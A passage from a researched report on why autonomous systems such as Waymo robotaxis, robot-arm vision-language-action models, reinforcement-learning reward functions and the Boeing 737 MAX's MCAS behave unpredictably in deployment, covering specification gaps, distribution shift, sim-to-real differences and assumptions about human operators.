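On the day of the incident, Waymo applied an interim fix that used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car was likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. This narrowed the operational design domain but left the cars' response to deep water to be fixed later. NHTSA noted in its letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the final remedy was still under development, and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

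The interim fix relied on whether a flood was likely in the area that day instead of whether the water ahead was too deep, and it missed a case too. On May 20 a sudden downpour flooded parts of Atlanta, and an empty Waymo got stuck in standing water. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, Waymo said this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any alert and before any of Waymo's own operational triggers took effect. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that official alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. But weather data would give no warning of floods with other causes, such as a burst water main, and AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that the company did not answer a question about such floods.

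One of the newspaper's videographers, Rachael Knudsen, was riding in a Waymo that afternoon and got stuck three times. The first time, the car drove into a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety. Pulling over is a standard response when a machine cannot determine what to do, but it works only if the place beside the road is safer than the road.

The instruction "stop at floodwater" would not fully capture what designers intend, as San Francisco's floods of November 18 show. Local accounts collected in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) describe a Waymo that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes. It blocked one of the few passable lanes, and other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get round it. Another passenger reported that his car had pulled over around ten times in an hour and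 a half. Waymo then suspended the service, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The accounts don't establish whether changes made because of the recall had anything to do with these stops. A fuller instruction would have to tell the car to go round the water if there is a safe way round, and otherwise to wait somewhere that doesn't force other people into it.

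### When the weaknesses occur together

One can only guess how the two insufficiencies combined in the flooded-road recall. Both appear more explicitly in another Waymo recall, which the company decided on in June 2026 after some cars had driven at speed into freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that the software wrongly prioritised keeping clear of other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone.

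Failing to recognise a construction zone is a performance insufficiency. A wrong order of priorities is closer to a specification insufficiency, although Waymo didn't use either term. The designers also wanted the cars to avoid other hazards. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. If a car moves over to avoid a hazard in its own lane, the closed lane beside it may look empty. A specification can list every goal correctly and still lead a car into a closed lane if it ranks the goals badly for that situation.

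The "and/or" also shows how hard it can be to separate the causes afterwards. If the software gives a 40% probability that some cones mark a closed lane, and the car drives between them, one engineer may blame the low probability and another the rule that allowed driving at 40%. Waymo's remedy addressed both explanations. It improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Cars can slow down without identifying a construction zone with certainty, so this helps when nobody knows exactly how good the recognition is.

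According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November after further incidents in construction zones. An earlier Waymo recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), concerned how the cars behave around a stopped school bus, another task human drivers are expected to know.

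### Rewards are specifications too

In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually learns to choose actions that earn a high total. Engineers write the formula that assigns the rewards, called the reward function, instead of writing rules for the behaviour. The reward function is still a specification, and it can leave out as much of what they intend as written rules can.

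Burton and colleagues examine AI Clinician, a system that advises doctors on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system works in four-hour steps and uses 48 measurements to assign each patient to one of 750 states. For each state, it recommends one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The doctors intend to cure the patient, but the specification is to take actions that will probably move the patient towards higher-scoring states. Burton and colleagues say the semantic gap lies in substituting this specification for the doctors' intention.

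The method looks only at the patient's present state and ignores the history. It also relies on the electronic record, which can't capture every way a body loses fluid. The system might therefore recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor at the bedside could see already had too much.

Checking the advice is also difficult. Testing it directly, by following the recommendations and seeing how patients do, could harm them. The developers instead estimated the value of the recommendations from records of what doctors had actually done. This required modeling the doctors as if they, like the system, decided from the patient's present state alone. Because the check shares this simplification with the design, it could miss a mistake caused by ignoring a patient's history. The system generally recommended more vasopressors and less fluid than patients had received. That could be an improvement,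 since some evidence links large volumes of fluid to higher mortality, but this kind of test is weak evidence either way.

In driving, a reward function has to weigh progress against crashes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose a way to work out how much crashing a given function tolerates. They compare three outcomes: the car completes its trip, the car stays parked, or the car crashes. Let the total rewards for these be $R_s$, $R_i$ and $R_c$. A sensible function ranks them $R_c < R_i < R_s$. There is then some probability of success $p$ at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

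$$p R_s + (1-p) R_c = R_i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{R_i - R_c}{R_s - R_c}.$$

Suppose a reward function gives 100 points for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −900 for a crash. Driving and staying parked then have the same average score when the probability of completing a trip is $p = 900/1000 = 0.9$, or nine completed trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 km long, that is one crash per 90 km, and a car that crashes any less often scores better by driving than by staying parked. Few people would accept a car that crashed this often, even though a penalty of 900 points looks severe next to a reward of 100.

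Designers can also start with the crash rate they will tolerate and calculate the penalty from it. With the same trips, a limit of one crash per million kilometres means at least 100,000 completed trips per crash, so the penalty has to be 10 million points. But the software crashes constantly early in training, and with such a large penalty the best-scoring behaviour it can find may be to stay parked. Engineers who want it to learn to drive therefore have a reason to choose a milder penalty, which then becomes part of the specification.

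Knox and colleagues applied this and several other checks to reward functions from published research on autonomous driving, not from commercial fleets, and found flaws in nearly all of them. Some functions ranked a crash above standing still. Those that ranked the two correctly tolerated far more frequent crashes than the researchers estimated for drunk teenage drivers. The tolerated rate does not predict how often a trained car would crash, because crashing less still earns a higher score. It is the crash rate the function accepts on average, and the designers had set it without noticing. They would surely have rejected one crash per 90 km if someone had asked them about it in plain words.

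### Finding the assumptions before they fail

Several of the failures above involve an assumption that may never have been written down, such as that a flood comes after a warning, or that the side of the road is safer than the road. Researchers have tried to expose such assumptions earlier by giving engineers lists of things to consider. Villamizar and colleagues, for instance, compiled a catalogue of 45 concerns for people who specify machine-learning systems, covering the system's objectives, the users' experience, the infrastructure, the model and the data.

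A catalogue like this is useful because the information is spread across different people. When Heyn and colleagues studied how companies define the surroundings in which a perception system must work, they found missing documentation, no standard way to write the definitions, and too little involvement of the developers who build the driving functions. A weather specialist may know something that the engineer who sets the weather controls doesn't, such as that flash floods can arrive before the alert. If the two of them discuss the weather because it is on the list, they have a fair chance of finding the problem.

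Lists help less with assumptions that nobody recognises as assumptions. An entry such as "consider heavy rain" would prompt a team to ask whether the cars can drive in it, and the team might then add weather controls. To find the weakness that appeared in Atlanta, someone would also have to ask what those controls depend on. That question applies to every precaution, including any added because of an earlier answer, so a team has to stop asking at some point.

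Assumptions about the whole fleet are particularly easy to miss when engineers specify one car at a time. During a power cut in San Francisco in 2025, about 1,600 Waymo cars stalled. According to the San Francisco Chronicle, as quoted by Slashdot, the cars needed a human operator to confirm what they should do at traffic lights that had lost power. Hundreds of requests overwhelmed the system, so the cars waited in the street for answers. Requiring confirmation is a sensible precaution for a single car, and an engineer could have checked that case thoroughly without finding anything wrong, because the problem depended on how many cars sent requests at the same time.

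## Why does a machine that passed its tests behave differently in use?

Tests show engineers how a machine behaved in the situations they tried and on the equipment they used. Engineers have to infer how it will behave elsewhere. Much of the recent evidence on how well that inference works comes from robot arms, because a researcher can move a camera or a bowl, run the same software again and count the successes. These counts show whether a success rate from testing still holds when conditions change, so they measure predictability on average.

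### When use differs from the test

A test score is an average over the situations in the test. If $p(x)$ is the share of situation $x$ in the test and $s(x)$ is the machine's success rate in that situation, the score is $\sum_x p(x)\,s(x)$. Under distribution shift, the shares in use differ from those in the test, so the machine's average success rate can differ too.

Suppose a pedestrian detector finds 99% of people by day and 80% at night, and 95% of the test scenes are in daylight. Its score is $0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.80$, or about 98%. If 40% of the people it meets in use are out at night, it finds only about 91% of them, missing nine people in a hundred instead of two, although nobody has changed the detector. It already had the weakness at night, a performance insufficiency, when it was tested. If the test had contained no night scenes, the score would not have reflected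 that weakness.

Many robot arms now run on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Developers often report these models' scores on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO tests models on the same tasks they were trained on, with the objects shifted too little for a person to notice. Leading models succeed more than 90% of the time under these conditions.

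Zhou and colleagues then moved the objects further. The models OpenVLA and π0 failed every time once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place in the simulation. A stronger model, π0.5, reached that point at about 0.4 units. When the researchers removed the salad dressing, the arm still reached for the spot where it usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made almost the same movements as before. The models seem to have memorised where to reach in a familiar scene.

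*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models while changing seven conditions, one at a time. One of the best models, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 97.1% of the time in the original scenes. That fell to 59.7% when the camera moved and 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose, but only to 92.4% when the background changed. Not all of these changes were small. The camera could move back to twice its usual distance, for example, so the 37-point drop doesn't show what a slight knock would do.

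A good score under changed conditions can also mislead. Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by only 15.6 points, largely because the model was ignoring them rather than understanding them. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction entirely, the model did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, it almost always failed, and it tended to carry out the original task.

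### Equal scores, different machines

In LIBERO the salad dressing always stands in nearly the same place, so a model that has learned to find the bottle gets the same score as one that has learned to reach for that place. The training examples don't determine which of the two a model learns. This is called underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues, who made the term common in 2020, found it even among models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

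The models that Fei and colleagues compared also differ in other ways, including their design and training data, but the results still show how little one can learn from a test score. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Original scenes | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Noisy images | Objects rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
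| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 | 77.1 |

The first three models score within about one point of each other in the original scenes, so a buyer who saw only that column would have no reason to prefer any of them. But π0 does much better than UniVLA with noisy images and much worse with a new starting pose.

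The last two rows show one cause. OpenVLA-OFT normally uses one camera on the arm's wrist and another that views the whole scene. Removing the wrist camera lowers its score by less than two points in the original scenes but by 43 points when the other camera moves. An engineer trying to save money on parts could conclude from the original scores that the wrist camera was unnecessary.

The same thing happens on harder tests. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored 30 models on simulated two-armed tasks, giving partial credit for unfinished work. On the tasks that test generalisation, the two best models scored 21.98 and 21.25 out of 100 in standard scenes. With random backgrounds, lighting and clutter, their scores fell to 1.57 and 6.98, respectively.

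### From simulation to hardware

Simulated tests are cheap and can't injure anyone, so engineers do as much testing as they can in software. But a simulation contains only the physics its developers included. Real surfaces have more or less friction than simulated ones, motors respond late, sensors add noise, and parts wear.

Hickok (2026) measured the difference directly in *SO-101 Bench*. He built a simulation of a cheap robot arm on a tabletop, then ran five control systems on both the simulated and the real arm, using the same software and the same 45 arrangements of objects for each. Every system did worse on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The best fell from 84% to 64%, and GR00T N1.7, a model from Nvidia, fell from 56% to 24%.

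GR00T put a single object in the bin in nine out of nine simulated attempts and in three out of nine real ones. One cause was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily, which counted as a failure. The physics engine may still have calculated every collision correctly for the weight it was given.

The simulation did rank the five systems in the same order as tests on the real arm. If that holds generally, developers could use simulation to choose between designs even when they can't trust its success rates. *Colosseum V2* (2026) supports this to some extent. The relative effect of each change in conditions differs between its simulation and hardware by only 12.3 percentage points on average, although the simulation doesn't predict success rates on hardware precisely.

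A model's performance in simulation doesn't always predict its performance on a real robot. Chen and colleagues tested ten models in simulation and on real robots, and the model that ranked eighth in simulation ranked second in reality. The simulated and real tasks were different, which may explain part of the change. Simulation can also be too pessimistic. In *SimFoundry* (2026), the model π0 stacked dishes in 34% of simulated attempts and 100% of real ones. A developer therefore can't correct a simulated score simply by subtracting a safety margin.

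A test can easily hide a machine's delays. The best system in Hickok's study is an agent in which a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, writes code to move the arm and calls a separate learned model, Galaxea 0.5, to grasp things. Its median attempt on the real arm took 197 seconds, compared with 38 for Galaxea 0.5 alone. Hickok didn't count the language model's computing time against the time limit. During that time the simulator was paused, and the real arm held still. The delay makes little difference when the objects are a toy boat and a camera on a table, but a toddler reaching for the boat would keep moving while the model computed.

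Even two copies of one robot differ slightly because their parts vary and wear. Hickok cites other tests of the same cheap arm in which the motors' zero positions varied from one arm to the next, a camera was misaligned, and the test objects wore down during the trials.

Simulation can also give a false impression of predictability within limits. Farrell and colleagues describe a study of a spacecraft that grasps debris with a robotic arm and pulls it closer. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements in a restricted form of English that software can translate into logic, covering matters such as choosing a good place to grip, avoiding collisions and applying the right force. They proved some properties mathematically and checked others with monitors while the system ran.

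They then tried the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that seemed to be met in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware. Meeting a requirement about force depends on how well the gripper can apply and measure that force, and a simulated gripper may do both perfectly. The monitors did detect faults that the engineers had introduced on purpose, which shows that they work for faults somebody has thought of.

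### Small errors over many steps

A robot that clears a table has to do many things in a row. If it does each of 20 steps correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the whole sequence with probability

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82.$$

The machine fails to complete the sequence almost one time in five. To complete it 99% of the time, the machine would need to succeed at each step about 99.95% of the time.

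Errors are independent if success or failure at one step doesn't change the chances at any other. Often they aren't independent, and the success rate for the whole sequence can then be higher or lower than 82%. Suppose the only cause of failure is a greasy gripper, which spoils every step on one day in a hundred. Each step still succeeds 99% of the time, but so does the whole sequence, because all the failures happen on the same days. A robot that notices a dropped fork and picks it up again can also succeed more than 82% of the time.

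If a machine still succeeds at each of twenty steps 99% of the time, it must complete the whole sequence at least 80% of the time, because twenty 1% risks of failure add up to at most 20%. If it completes the sequence less often than that, at least some steps must be less reliable in the sequence than they were in testing.

A robot that passed its tests can behave differently in use when its own small errors cause distribution shift, putting it in positions it never encountered in training. An arm that grips a cup slightly off centre starts the next step from an unfamiliar position and does it less accurately, so the following step starts from an even less familiar one. If the robot's success rate starts at 99% and drops by half a percentage point with each step, the 20th step still succeeds 89.5% of the time, but the robot completes all 20 steps only about 30% of the time.

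Chen and colleagues tested models on a task where the robot passes a key from one hand to the other and inserts it in a lock. Many models that failed to hand over or align the key made the insertion movement anyway. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) describes real-robot trials in which errors of perception and movement accumulated until the robot lost track of the task or could no longer recover. The best of the three methods compared succeeded in 15 of 30 trials.

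Sometimes multiplying the success rates of individual steps doesn't predict how often a machine will complete them in sequence. Zhou and colleagues found a model that could reliably put a bowl on a stove and reliably turn the stove on, but consistently failed when a single instruction asked for both.

Changes in the surroundings can also do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each combination, and found that success was generally lower than multiplying the separate effects would predict. For example, if a moved camera and noisy images each left a robot with 80% of its usual success rate, that calculation would predict 64% with both. Testing one change at a time therefore tends to make a machine look sturdier than it is.

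Chen and colleagues report the largest set of real-robot results here, and also the worst. They ran ten models on 18 physical tasks, such as hanging mugs and putting tubes in a rack, with ten attempts at each. The best model, π0.5, completed 12.8% of its attempts, while people operating the same robots by remote control completed all of them, so the arms were capable of the work. With partial credit π0.5 scored 22.9 out of 100, because it often got partway through a task but didn't finish. One of the weakest models moved so erratically that people had to watch it closely or intervene for safety, whereas in a simulation the same jerky movements might only have lowered its score.

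### What people who test automated cars find difficult

Researchers can list the test conditions for a robot arm in a table, but for a car on public roads, choosing the conditions is a large part of the problem.

Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues (2022), in *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles*, interviewed 13 experts, ten from industry and three from research institutes. Most of the challenges the experts mentioned concerned scenario-based testing, in which engineers put the car through chosen traffic situations instead of driving it for a certain distance. "Which scenarios do I test? That's the key question," said one expert, who also wanted a formal rule for when engineers have tested enough. Others wanted software that could search the enormous number of possible situations for a small set that covers them.

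Even a well-chosen scenario may not occur when the test is run. Suppose engineers want to know how a car reacts when a cyclist swerves in front of it at close range. A cautious car may slow down early, so the cyclist never gets that close. This may be good driving, but the engineers still don't know what the car would do in an emergency. Many of the experts found it hard to turn the condition they wanted to test into a scenario that a computer could run, partly because the car may avoid it.

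Several experts said that nobody could yet approve a car on simulation alone. Rain, snow and fog affect cameras, radar and laser scanners in different ways, so each sensor needs its own simulated version of the weather. The simulated drivers around the car have to behave like people, which one expert called "totally complex". Simulators can also interpret the same scenario file differently, so a pass in one program may not mean quite the same as a pass in another. One expert worried about effects that nobody had thought to simulate. The weight of Hickok's bin is a small example.

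The first author conducted and analysed all the interviews, and two of the four authors worked for Volkswagen. The study lists difficulties but doesn't show how common each is. It is also four years old, and simulators have improved. But the central complaint, that nobody can say how far to trust a simulated result, still fits the robot-arm studies of 2026.

*Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2023) draws on interviews with 13 people from seven companies in Sweden about how companies find the situations most likely to expose a danger. Engineers can ask experts to imagine such situations, extract them from driving data and accident reports, or have software search for them in a simulator. The interviewees found weaknesses in every approach, and the companies did little to explore the approaches together.

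No single approach is enough. Experts can list only what occurs to them, driving records contain only what has already happened, and a search program can vary only what its simulator includes. All three might miss a burst water main that floods a dry road. Song and colleagues recommend combining the approaches, which helps to the extent that they miss different things.

### How far broader training narrows the gap

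Many engineers would attribute these failures to narrow training. If a model was trained on images from only one camera angle, they would train it on images from many more.

There is good evidence that training on more varied scenes helps a model cope with changed conditions. Fei and colleagues gave one version of OpenVLA-OFT more than 20,000 extra examples from varied scenes. Its overall success rate under changed conditions rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports a similar effect in a newer model that also learned from large amounts of video. Training on the altered scenes raised its success rate with a moved camera from 58.1% to 95.4%.

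The extra examples that nearly solved the camera problem for Fei and colleagues helped much less with new starting poses, where success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) also finds that a model that tolerates visual changes may not tolerate a new starting pose. Its own model's score rose from 80.2% to 91.8% after training on altered scenes, but the paper makes clear that the higher score doesn't show how the model would handle changes it had never seen. Once developers train a machine on the kinds of change in a test, the test is no longer a good measure of how the machine handles surprises.

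Newer models also do better without such preparation. The best of the original models that Fei and colleagues tested in 2025 succeeded 69.6% of the time across all the changes, while ZimaBlue reached 86.7% in 2026 before training on any altered scenes. Newer models still have weaknesses, which vary from model to model. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success from new starting poses but only 58.4% when the objects are rearranged. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) handles noisy images very well, but its success rate falls to 9.8% when the camera moves.

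An average across all the changes can hide how much a model's success depends on the kind of change. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) compares a new model with π0.5 on four of the changes from LIBERO-PRO. The new model looks slightly better on average, succeeding 62.1% of the time against 53.3% for π0.5. But π0.5 succeeds 96% of the time under one kind of change and less than 1% under another, while the new model stays between 57% and 73%. An owner who could rule out the changes that π0.5 handles badly might prefer it, but one who had no idea what would change would probably be better off with the new model, even though it fails at more than a third of the tasks.

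Recent results from general-purpose language models, which learn from far more varied material than robot demonstrations, support the reply. In the simulated results that Chen and colleagues published in July 2026, the best model succeeded 8.8% of the time. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 22.5% by controlling the arms directly. The model succeeded only 4% of the time on tasks that need precision, and experts operating the simulated robots had averaged 76% across all the tasks.

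In Hickok's simulation, the agent that used GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded with 85% of familiar objects and 80% of objects of a kind absent from the robot's training examples. When Galaxea 0.5 alone was asked to place one object next to another, its success rate fell from 71% with familiar objects to 19% with unfamiliar ones. The agent left the grasping to Galaxea 0.5, so most of its advantage with unfamiliar objects came from reasoning about the scene. On the real arm, the agent succeeded in seven of 15 attempts with unfamiliar kinds of object, compared with four for Galaxea 0.5, so its broad knowledge had not removed the difference between simulation and hardware.

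Field testing deals with that difference directly, because the bins have their real weight. It can be quick for a robot arm; Chen and colleagues completed 180 physical attempts in under three and a half hours. Testing cars takes far longer, and deciding how many miles are enough is a separate statistical question. One of the experts interviewed by Beringhoff and colleagues saw great potential in using whole fleets to detect new situations, though processing the data would take a lot of work. The interviewees also expected the relevant situations to change once automated cars are on the road, so testers may learn of some only after release, when passengers and other road users have already encountered them.

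## What do designers wrongly assume about the people around the machine?

An autonomous machine's safety also depends on what the people around it do. A robotaxi company relies on remote staff to respond to queries from the car, on passengers to stay in their seats until it stops, and on police officers and firefighters to know how to deal with a driverless car. These people are part of the deployed system, and its designers make assumptions about all of them.

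These assumptions matter most for predictability within limits. Suppose engineers prove that a car never leaves its lane if the driver takes over within five seconds of a warning. The proof depends on the driver responding in time, just as it may depend on sensor readings arriving on schedule. Engineers can measure and control a sensor's timing fairly easily, but a driver's reaction time varies with practice, tiredness and whatever else is happening.

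### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* why a human operator makes a poor backup for an automatic system. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

She starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and wants to eliminate them. But designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble in operation. They also automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

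Taking over from an automatic system requires skill. Experienced operators correct a process with a few smooth actions, while beginners overshoot and make it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching the system may control the process like a beginner. But operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which usually requires more skill than normal operation.

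Operators who control a plant by hand also know what state it is in and what it is likely to do next. This knowledge takes time to build up, so some operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. Someone who has to step in suddenly must act without this knowledge.

People aren't good at watching for rare failures. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also compensate for a developing fault, which hides the fault until it's too late to correct.

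Operators can practise on simulators, but not for faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

Invented numbers can show how much this can matter. Suppose a driver-assistance system needs its driver to step in once every 10 hours, and drivers fail to do so 1% of the time. They then miss one intervention per 1,000 hours. Engineers improve the system until it needs help once every 1,000 hours, so someone who drives for an hour a day now steps in about once every three years instead of every ten days. If drivers with so little practice fail 30% of the time, they miss one intervention about every 3,300 hours. The system needs help 100 times less often, but the driver and system together are only about three times safer.

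### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers call the designers' picture of a job "work as imagined" and what people actually do "work as done". Bainbridge gives two examples of the difference. A classic way to keep operators attentive is to make them write readings in a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

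Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch constantly and be ready to take over. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) reports interviews with 17 of its users, conducted between March and July 2024. One called it "babysitting". Another said it was like having "almost 2 sets of drivers", because he had to watch the traffic and check the car for mistakes. A third described intersections where the car behaved the same way 98 times out of 100 and then suddenly did something different. These users could predict the car fairly well on average, but a supervisor with a second or two to react would need to predict each action, and they couldn't.

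Several of Bainbridge's ironies appear in the interviews. One user said he had briefly fallen asleep on the highway, and another felt nervous when he went back to driving manually. A third sometimes turned the system off "just to stay sharp". Several had no systematic instruction and learned from YouTube, other users or trial and error. One said he had to rebuild his trust after each software update because what he had learned about the car might no longer apply.

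Some users also mixed driving with supervising. When the car hesitated at an intersection, they pressed the accelerator without switching the system off. Mukherjee and colleagues cite an earlier study of 26 safety drivers, who ride in test vehicles to prevent accidents. These drivers similarly steered or braked early to compensate for weaknesses they had come to know. Such habits probably make individual trips safer, but they can also hide the weaknesses from the manufacturer, because the person may have contributed as much to a smooth trip as the software did.

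Experience with the system helped in some ways. Several users learned where it tended to make mistakes, and one found taking over less frightening after doing it a few times. This is consistent with Bainbridge's argument, since a system that makes mistakes fairly often gives its supervisor regular practice, and one that made fewer mistakes would give less.

The interviews can't show how often users fall asleep or fail to step in. The researchers recruited mostly through social media and personal recommendations, and 15 of the 17 participants were in the heaviest-use category (90% or more). They may be more enthusiastic and more practised than the average owner.

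### Pilots and the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within minutes of take-off, killing all 346 people on board. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS was automatic rather than autonomous, because it applied a fixed rule to a sensor reading. When the angle between the wings and the oncoming air seemed too steep, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

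MCAS measured this angle with one sensor at a time. On both flights the sensor gave a false high reading, so MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could counter this with switches on the control wheel, but five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could push the nose down again.

According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing assumed that pilots in such a situation would readily recognise the unintended movement, counter it immediately, and follow a memorised procedure that includes cutting off electric power to the stabiliser. Partly on this basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determines the safety requirements for the equipment, procedures and training.

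Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator that reproduced only the stabiliser's movement and its direct effects, not the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. In the real flights, that reading also activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall, and led to airspeed and altitude alerts. Unlike the simulator pilots, who had one problem to identify, the crews had to work out which of several warnings to deal with first.

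Three crews faced the problem, and each responded differently:

| Flight | What the pilots did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first crash | Countered MCAS several times, cut off the power, restored it, then cut it off again when the problem returned | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | Countered MCAS more than 20 times, but did not fully counter the last few inputs | Crashed, 189 deaths |
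| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Apparently cut off the power with the nose still out of balance; the power was apparently back on shortly before the crash | Crashed, 157 deaths |

The first crew landed safely despite the failure, but that doesn't show that Boeing could count on every crew to respond correctly within seconds. Working from preliminary accident data, the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots. It also noted that official guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond correctly, and Boeing said it used the same assumptions for all its models. Robert Sumwalt, then the board's chairman, said in an NTSB announcement that the pilots had not behaved as Boeing and its regulator expected.

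Boeing had evidence that a slow pilot reaction could be disastrous. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites a Boeing document from July 2015. The document gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds and recorded that the failure was catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten. The committee found that Boeing never shared this result with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

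In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6 and activate at lower speeds. Boeing repeated the pilot evaluation in a simulator and kept the classification as "major". On the day that managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual and training material. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The committee couldn't determine whether the technical pilot knew about it. Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the final design many times.

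Boeing could have designed the 737 MAX to rely less on pilots, as one of its earlier aircraft shows. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure compares the 737 MAX with the KC-46, a military refuelling aircraft that also has MCAS. On the KC-46, MCAS uses at least two sensors, moves the stabiliser only once per activation, and has limited power to push the nose down. Pilots can deactivate it by pulling back on the stick, as they would naturally do if the nose dropped.

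### Remote staff and the San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. As mentioned earlier, about 1,600 Waymo cars stalled, and their requests for confirmation overwhelmed the remote staff.

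Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but may occasionally request a confirmation check before proceeding, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). These checks are a form of remote assistance, in which people advise a machine from a distance without driving it continuously.

Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, so the rule often worked. Waymo had introduced the checks with staff as a precaution when its service was much smaller, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. But staff had only had to answer a small number of requests then, so this experience didn't show that they could answer requests from much of a city at once.

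Waymo doesn't say how many requests came in, how many people answered them or how long the cars waited, but an example with invented numbers can show how quickly a backlog can grow. Suppose 20 people each need half a minute per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, 10 requests arrive per minute and no car waits long. If a power cut raises this to 100 per minute, the backlog grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a request then will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

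The delays can also make the original problem worse, because a waiting car blocks the street. According to a commentary from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025), some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff might then have to free certain cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to park and returned them to their depots in waves. It also began giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could pass dark traffic lights more decisively. This should reduce requests to staff in the next power cut, but another kind of event could still cause a surge. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that regulators should require proof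 that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

### When the need for help makes help worse

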